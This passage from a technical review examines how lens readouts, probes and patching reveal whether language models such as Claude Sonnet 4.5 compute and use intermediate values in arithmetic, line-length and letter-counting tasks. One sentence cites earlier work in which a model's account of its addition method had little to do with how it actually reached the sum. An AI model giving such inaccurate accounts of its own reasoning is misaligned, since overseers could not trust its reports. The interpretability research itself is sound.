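Values can also become readable in the right order even if the model computed them together. A value's rank depends on its score relative to the others, which can change without any new calculation. Suppose that at depth 60 the hidden state already contains all three values, and the lens gives 21, 42 and 49 scores of 5, 4 and 3 (invented figures). If later layers raise the score of 42 to 6 and then that of 49 to 7, the top-ranked value will be 21, then 42, then 49, although those layers only amplified results the model already had.

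Such a model could reach the answer without using 21. It could double 4 and 17 separately to get 8 and 34, then add 8, 34 and 7. The value 21 might be a by-product that no later layer uses.

The position of the readout also matters, because the model can calculate at tokens before the last one. The hidden state at the closing parenthesis can draw on everything in "( 4 + 17 )", so the model could work out 21 there at depth 40 and copy it to "=" at depth 71. The rank at "=" would then show when the model copied the sum, not when it computed it. In models that reason through extra hidden positions before they answer, the steps may be spread over positions instead of layers. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tracks the logit-lens probability of the correct intermediate state across these positions to distinguish a model that builds the result gradually from one that commits to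 an answer early.

Information can start to affect a model's answer many layers before it becomes readable. Baeumel and colleagues compared problems that differ only in the operator, such as 78 + 62 and 78 − 62. They replaced the output of one attention layer at the last token with its output on the other problem. Doing this at layer 14 lowered the probability of the correct answer by more than 30%. But the logit lens didn't reliably show "+" until layer 37, where it appeared with an average probability of 0.99. Someone relying on the readouts would conclude that the operator reached the last token more than 20 layers later than it did.

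The layer at which a step appears also depends on the lens, as it did for the question whose answer was "red". *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, compares two lenses on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The J-lens showed "Spiders" at layer 21, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The model's calculation was the same in both cases, so at least one lens gives the wrong layer for when the model identified the animal.

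Intermediate values can be hard to see with the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that on the 3² − 2 task, both the J-lens and the logit lens showed "nine" and then "seven". The tuned lens mostly showed predictions for the copied text, with "nine" appearing only at some layers and lower in the list of predictions.

They also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, including one set that tests the order of operations in arithmetic. For each lens, they measured how often the intermediate concept appeared among the top $k$ tokens at any layer, and combined the results for different values of $k$. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. It scored well above the logit lens on the order of operations, and the tuned lens scored below both.

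The tuned lens may show an answer early because the model has already computed it, but the lens, like a probe, can also do part of the calculation itself. Its trained matrix could produce an early "49" by adding the operands before any layer of the model had done so. An early answer in the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model computed it early. Nor does a missing intermediate value give strong evidence that the model skipped a step.

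The J-lens has the opposite weakness. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) derives its readout as an expectation over the model's anticipated outputs. The J-lens would therefore give a low rank to a value that affects a calculation without making the model more likely to write it. The J-lens also reads early layers poorly, so Opus 4.5 may have computed 21 in the first third of its layers even though 21 is absent from the readouts there.

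### What interventions add

Patching can test whether Opus 4.5 used 21 and 42 to reach its answer. In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues describe how they changed each of the three values in Opus 4.5, one layer at a time:

1. Collect the hidden states at layer $\ell$ for many prompts in which the first sum is 21, and average them.
2. Do the same for prompts in which the first sum is some other number $v$.
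3. Add the difference between the two averages to the hidden state for the original problem,
$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \bar h_\ell(v) - \bar h_\ell(21).$$
4. Let the model continue, and subtract the score of 49 from the score of the answer that $v$ implies. A positive result means that the model now prefers the new answer.
5. Repeat this for every layer and for several values of $v$, and then for 42 and 49 in place of 21.

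If the model follows the expected steps, a change to an early value should carry through the remaining operations. The table uses 30 as an example of $v$.

| Value replaced | Answer implied by v | Answer if v = 30 | Depth at which the answer flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2v + 7 | 67 | about 71 |
| 42 | v + 7 | 37 | about 79 |
| 49 | v | 30 | the last few layers |

Replacing 21 had no effect at earlier or later layers. The depths match those at which the J-lens first ranked 21 and 42 at the top.

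This is good evidence against the objection that the values might merely become readable in order. Replacing 21 at depth 71 would have left the answer at 49 if the model had computed 42 and 49 independently of 21, or if it had already computed all three by then. The results fit a calculation in which the model uses 21 at around depth 71 and soon afterwards depends on 42 instead.

The patch might work by inserting the final answer directly, but the results make this unlikely. Prompts with a larger first sum tend to have larger products and answers, so the difference between two averages could include a change in the final answer. If that were how the patch worked, replacing 21 should also have succeeded in the last few layers, where replacing 49 did, but it failed there.

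The averages don't depend on the J-lens, so they would include a 21 stored along a direction that the lens can't read. If the patch was at "=", where the ranks were measured, its failure before depth 71 suggests that the sum wasn't yet there in a usable form. But the model may already have computed it at another position.

This test has shown causal ordering for only one expression in one model, and two of the three depths were only two sampled layers apart. Experiments with factual questions suggest that the pattern is more general. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider first. Gurnee and colleagues used 50 such prompts and swapped the J-lens direction of the intermediate concept for that of another concept of the same kind, for example replacing "spider" with "ant". In Sonnet 4.5, this produced the matching new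 answer in 70% of cases. When the swap worked, changing the intermediate concept took effect about 17 points of depth earlier, at the median, than changing the answer.

### Which operations the model applies

Gurnee and colleagues also examined how one value leads to the next in Sonnet 4.5. For the same arithmetic problem, they built an attribution graph, a diagram showing the estimated contribution of each part of a hidden state to later parts. They labelled the parts that were J-lens directions and grouped everything else into unlabelled remainders. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 appeared at the last token in the expected order. The researchers then tested the graph by swapping J-lens directions at every token position throughout the upper half of the model.

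| Swap | Calculation after the swap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 becomes the top answer |
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| 7 for another number | 42 plus that number | new answer gains probability, 49 stays on top |
| 4 or 17 for another number | a different first sum | almost no effect |

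The first two rows are the best evidence against reading 42 as an estimate of the answer. Swapping in 63 led to an output of 133 in one place and 70 in the other, so the model applied different operations to it. If both readouts had been estimates of the answer, each swap should have pushed the output towards 63.

The third row shows that the steps needn't match the symbols in the problem. The model seems to have combined "times" and "2" into a single operation, doubling, and the multiplier 2 never appeared as a separate part of the graph. Checking only for the expected intermediate numbers would have missed this step, because "doubled" isn't one of them.

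The graph covers only part of the computation, because most of the influence on the answer passed through the unlabelled remainders. The estimated contribution of "doubled" to 42 was fairly weak, although the swap shows that it mattered. The group of directions labelled 21 also included 26 and 29. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the method sometimes picking a neighbouring number while the exact value is still forming. Because the swaps covered many layers at once, they show which steps depend on which others, but not when each step happens. The evidence for timing comes from the patches in Opus 4.5.

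Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.2-3B represents the order of operations. From the hidden state at an operator, a probe classified that operation as first or second with 100% accuracy. The researchers also exchanged selected components of the hidden states at "+" and "*" in expressions such as "3 + 4 * 5 =", where the correct answer is 23. In several cases, the model's top answer changed to the result of doing the operations in the wrong order, which would be 35 in this example. Exchanging the operators themselves would have given 3 × 4 + 5 = 17, so the exchanged components seem to affect the order more than the operations. But the researchers had ranked the components by how much each raised the score of the wrong answer, so some success was to be expected. Unlike the patches in Opus 4.5, these exchanges didn't replace an intermediate value.

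The last row of the Sonnet table leaves the first addition unexplained. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model adds 4 and 17 outside the part of the hidden state that the J-lens can read. But they made the swaps only in the upper half of the model, so the swaps would also have failed if the model had already finished the addition in earlier layers. The graph also fits this alternative, because the number 21 received input from the position of "17" and none from the position of "4". The position of "17" comes after "( 4 +", so it could already contain the sum.

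Patching at the earlier positions would help decide between the two explanations. Researchers could replace the sum at "17" or at the closing parenthesis, one layer at a time, and find the last layer at which this still changes the answer. If the patch stopped changing the answer shortly before 21 appeared at "=", the model would have computed the sum earlier and copied it to "=". The readout at "=" would then give the right order for the three values but the wrong layer for the first step.

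## Numbers that can be read but are not used

When researchers replaced the 21 in the calculation that runs through 21, 42 and 49, the answer changed, so that value was both readable and in use. The two don't always go together. Imagine a toy model that stores a count $n$ along two perpendicular directions of length one,

$$h = n\,r + n\,u,$$

and a lens that reads only $r$. If later layers take the count from $r$, changing the component that the lens reads will change the answer. If they take it from $u$, the lens still shows the right count, but changing what it shows does nothing, because the readable copy is idle. And if the model stores only $n\,u$, later layers can use the count although the lens shows no number at all.

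| Case | Readout or probe | Effect of changing the readable value | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable and used | Shows the number | The answer changes to match | Claude states the length of a line |
| Readable but idle | Shows the number | None | A small transformer extracts one digit of a number |
| Used but not readable as a number token | Shows no number | None | Claude breaks lines at a fixed width |

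### The length of a line

A model that continues text with a fixed line width has to track how many characters the current line contains to break it in the right place. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model adds up token lengths, and the character counts lie along curves that occupy only a few dimensions of the hidden state. Families of features divide each curve into stretches, much like place cells, the neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. Attention heads then transform the curves to predict line breaks. A code like this can work without pointing towards "46" or any other number token.

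The J-lens study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, revisited the task using eleven passages and three instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the passage with the same line width, state the character count, or give the first letter of the count. The researchers then repeated each task, replacing the J-lens directions for 40 to 49 with those for 60 to 69 at every token position. The table shows the results for one passage.

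| Task | Positions with a number among the top three tokens | Output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | 0 | Line break in about the right place | Same line break |
| State the count | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | More than 20 | F | S |

Across the eleven passages, Sonnet did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. Its answers to the two questions reliably followed the swap, but its line breaks didn't.

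An exact swap would have turned 46 into 66. The 65 may come from a readout that mixes nearby counts, as in the earlier example where 39, 41 and 43 appeared alongside "forty". The first letter is a coarser test, because the forties and fifties both begin with F, and the sixties and seventies with S.

The first letter is still relevant to format, because the swapped directions belonged to digit tokens while the answer depends on how the number is spelled in words. Swapping them was enough to change the first letter, so Sonnet seems to derive the spelling from a state that can be read out as digit tokens. However, the directions for "46" and "forty" may overlap, in which case the swap changed both.

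The swap's failure to move the line break adds little evidence beyond the empty readout. If the hidden state hardly points along either of the two directions, swapping them changes almost nothing. The better evidence for a hidden count is that Sonnet breaks lines correctly and that a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, has the curved code.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Dehaene (who proposed the triple-code model of human number processing), Naccache and colleagues interpret this result as the same information passing from automatic to accessible processing when the task demands it. They also point to earlier work on addition, in which a language model's account of its method had little to do with how it reached the sum.

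When someone asks Sonnet for the count, it might count again by another method instead of reporting the count it uses for line breaks. Researchers could test this by shifting the hidden state along the curve while the model answers. If the stated count shifted by the same amount, the model would be reporting the line-break count.

### Swapping "three" for another number

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether one J-lens direction can supply an argument to many different operations. In prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, they swapped the direction for "France" with the one for "China", and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They extended the test to four kinds of argument, namely countries, months, animals and number words. Each kind had four functions and four arguments, which make 12 ordered pairs, so there were 192 trials.

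The swap put the new argument's answer at the top in 76 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. At normal strength, the results depended heavily on the kind of argument:

| Argument | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals together | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |

Trials with months succeeded more often than trials with animals. In the failed trials, the model usually kept its original answer, though the new answer often appeared lower in the ranking.

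Gurnee and colleagues found that a swap's success depended on how strongly the original state pointed along the argument's J-lens direction. To illustrate with invented strengths, swapping "France" at 5 with "China" at 0.1 changes the state a lot, while swapping "three" at 0.2 with "five" at 0.1 barely changes it. Number words had the weakest states along their own directions, so their zero successes out of 48 don't show that the value of "three" goes unused, because the swaps may have barely changed how it was represented.

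Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may compute with small integers outside the part of the hidden state that the J-lens reads, or it may represent them there in a code that doesn't align with the number tokens. The lens does pick up some numbers the model uses, since swapping its number directions changed Sonnet's answers about line length.

Swapping along directions that don't come from the lens could help distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would average the hidden states over many prompts that involve three, do the same for five, and swap along the resulting directions. If one pair of directions changed the answers of all four functions, the model would have a general working code for small numbers that the lens misses. If each function responded only to its own pair, separate circuits outside that code would be more likely.

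Gurnee and colleagues have already built directions from averages for facts. They used 90 questions with an unstated intermediate concept, such as a country, and split each averaged direction into a lens part, which 25 J-lens directions can express, and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it produced the new answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's lens components at their original values. For these concepts, most of the causal effect passes through the part that the lens can read, but small numbers may be an exception.

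A single swap may also fail because the model uses both the number word and the digit. "Three" and "3" have separate J-lens directions, so swapping the word leaves the digit in place. When Gurnee and colleagues changed the opposite of "small" in the Chinese prompt, they swapped both "big" and "bigger". The equivalent test for numbers would swap "three" and "3" together. If that worked where the single swap failed, the model would probably be using both formats at once.

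### A readable value with no effect

The line-length experiment has no condition in which the count is readable but not used, because the readout contains no number when the model only breaks lines. A similar experiment on language does include such a condition. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet passages whose language was obvious but never named, and replaced the J-lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Sonnet changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence.

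Across eight such passages, the name of the language appeared in the readouts about equally often whether or not the swap affected the answer. This failure is more informative than the one with line breaks, because the component being swapped was substantial. The model clearly used information about the passage's language to continue it, but not the copy that the lens could read.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, report a case with numbers. They trained small transformers from scratch to write a number $N$ in base $B$ and give the digit at position $D$, counting from zero on the right. The answer is

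$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the steps are $16^1 = 16$, then $255/16 = 15.9375$, which rounds down to 15, and 15 modulo 16 is 15. Three models with ten layers averaged 99.83% on combinations of numbers and bases that they hadn't seen in training.

Darade and Thorat trained linear probes for each step at every token position and layer. As a check, they tried to predict the same quantities with a linear formula in $N$, $B$ and $D$.

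| Quantity | Where the probe did best | R² of the probe | R² of the linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | Position of $D$, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| $N/B^D$ | Position of $D$, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| $N/B^D$ rounded down | Position of $D$, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | Second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Probes on untrained models with random weights also recovered much of the information about the intermediate quantities, in some cases nearly as well as probes on trained models. These results therefore may not show a calculation in stages, even though the power can be read first, the quotient soon afterwards and the answer at the end.

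The test data partly explain this. They contained at most ten bases, which allow fewer than 60 combinations of $B$ and $D$, and the probes were fitted and tested on the same combinations. A probe with 384 weights can come close to looking up $B^D$ for each combination.

If the trained models calculated in these stages, we would expect the output positions to take the quotient from the position of $D$, where it was most readable. Because the quotient depends on all three inputs, Darade and Thorat used a donor prompt that differed from the original in only one of them. At every layer, they replaced what the output positions read from the position of $D$ with what that position supplies in the donor prompt.

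| Input that differs in the donor | Model keeps its original answer | Model gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

Suppose the original is the problem above, with the answer 15, and the donor has $N = 100$. The donor's quotient is 6.25, so the model should answer 6 if it takes the quotient from the position of $D$. According to the first row, it still answers 15. The output positions take $D$ from this position, but the quotient there has no effect on the answer.

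The timing also fits poorly with the probe results. Darade and Thorat blocked the output positions from attending to the position of $D$ at selected layers. Blocking layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, and extending the block down to layer 2 reduced it only to 91%. Also blocking layer 1 reduced it to 35%, close to the 32% when they blocked every layer. Attention at layer 1 reads the state that layer 0 produced, so the output positions get most of the information they need from the position of $D$ before the quotient is most readable.

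A search for a smaller sufficient circuit gave a similar result. The models still reached 93.4% with only about a fifth of the attention connections the researchers considered. In this smaller circuit, $N$, $B$ and $D$ travel to the output positions by mostly separate routes and meet only there.

The paper's title overstates its evidence, as Darade and Thorat largely acknowledge. They didn't work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, so the models may still compute a power and a quotient there. The experiment shows that the models don't use the copies at the position of $D$. Darade and Thorat suggest that these copies might exist because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so layers that learn to combine the inputs at the output may produce related quantities elsewhere as a by-product.

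Large language models also apply the same weights everywhere, so they too could contain numbers that can be read but are not used. How often they do is unknown, because the models studied are tiny and perform only one task.

### Letter counts and wrong answers

A value can also be readable when the model's answer is wrong, as with the probes that compared numbers in different notations better than the models did. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that models counting letters often compute the correct count, but their last layers then suppress it.

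Twelve open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, completed prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were 1, 2 and 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%. The base models scored close to that, and the instruction-tuned ones scored about 40%. The base Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers about evenly.

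Linear probes did much better. In Qwen2.5-3B, they recovered the number of times a letter occurs in a single token with over 90% accuracy in the early layers. At the last token of the word, they recovered the count for the whole word with over 80% accuracy, but accuracy stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. The probes could also read the count on prompts that the model answered incorrectly. No word appeared in both the training and test data, so the probes can't just have memorised words.

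Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter. A probe for "p" learns from its training labels to count p's, whereas the model has to get the letter from the prompt. The probe could therefore succeed on a hidden state that contains only the word's spelling. A good control would apply the probe for "p" to prompts that ask about "a". If it counted p's equally well there, the hidden state would contain the information needed to count any letter, and there would be no reason to think that the model had computed the count the prompt asked for.

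The evidence for suppression comes mainly from the logit lens. For prompts that the model got wrong, Datta and colleagues tracked the gap

$$\Delta_p = p(\text{model's answer}) - p(\text{correct answer})$$

through the layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, the attention heads in the last layer by 9, and the last MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP accounted for almost all of the widening, about 7.5 points.

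The gap can widen even if the correct answer gains probability. For example, if the correct answer rose from 5% to 20% while the wrong one rose from 6% to 40% (invented figures), the gap would grow from 1 to 20 percentage points. The gap must also be positive at the end, because the analysis includes only wrong answers. The widening gap shows that the last layers favour the wrong answer. Suppression of the correct answer could cause this, but so could a strong tendency to answer "1" with no usable count to counteract it.

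Activation patching adds some causal evidence. When Datta and colleagues patched one late attention head in Qwen from a prompt with the right count into a prompt with a different word or letter, the preference for the right count fell by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two prompts. That head seems to suppress the correct answer. A more direct test would be to disable the supposedly suppressive components and see whether the models start to count correctly. If their answers changed but were correct only at chance, the models had not been using the readable count.

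### What a readout can establish

A number at the top of a J-lens readout can be wrong. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to silently count the characters in a line, between 14% and 56% of the top-ranked number tokens matched the true length, depending on how they worded the instruction.

To show that the model uses the number, researchers have to change it and get the specific answer that the new number implies. Disrupting the original answer is weaker evidence, since almost any large disturbance can do that. A successful result also applies only to the task tested. Sonnet used its readable count to answer a question about line length, but that experiment is not evidence that it uses a count to break lines.

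When the lens doesn't find a number, this shows only that the lens finds none at that position and layer. The model may have computed the value at an earlier token, in layers that the lens reads poorly, or in a form that doesn't match any single token. Researchers can't use a swap to tell these possibilities apart, because the lens has given them no direction to swap. They need a direction from another source, such as averages over prompts with known values.

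The absence of a readable number is stronger evidence against a calculation in some tasks than in others. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions from Sonnet's hidden states at every position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to write. This reduced performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, much more when the model had to answer directly than when it could write out its steps. They infer that written steps replace intermediate results that the model would otherwise hold in readable form. This inference is tentative because the removed directions may have represented the story in the problem rather than its numbers. If it is right, the absence of 21 in a multi-step problem is some evidence that the model used another method, while the absence of 46 at a line break is almost no evidence of that.
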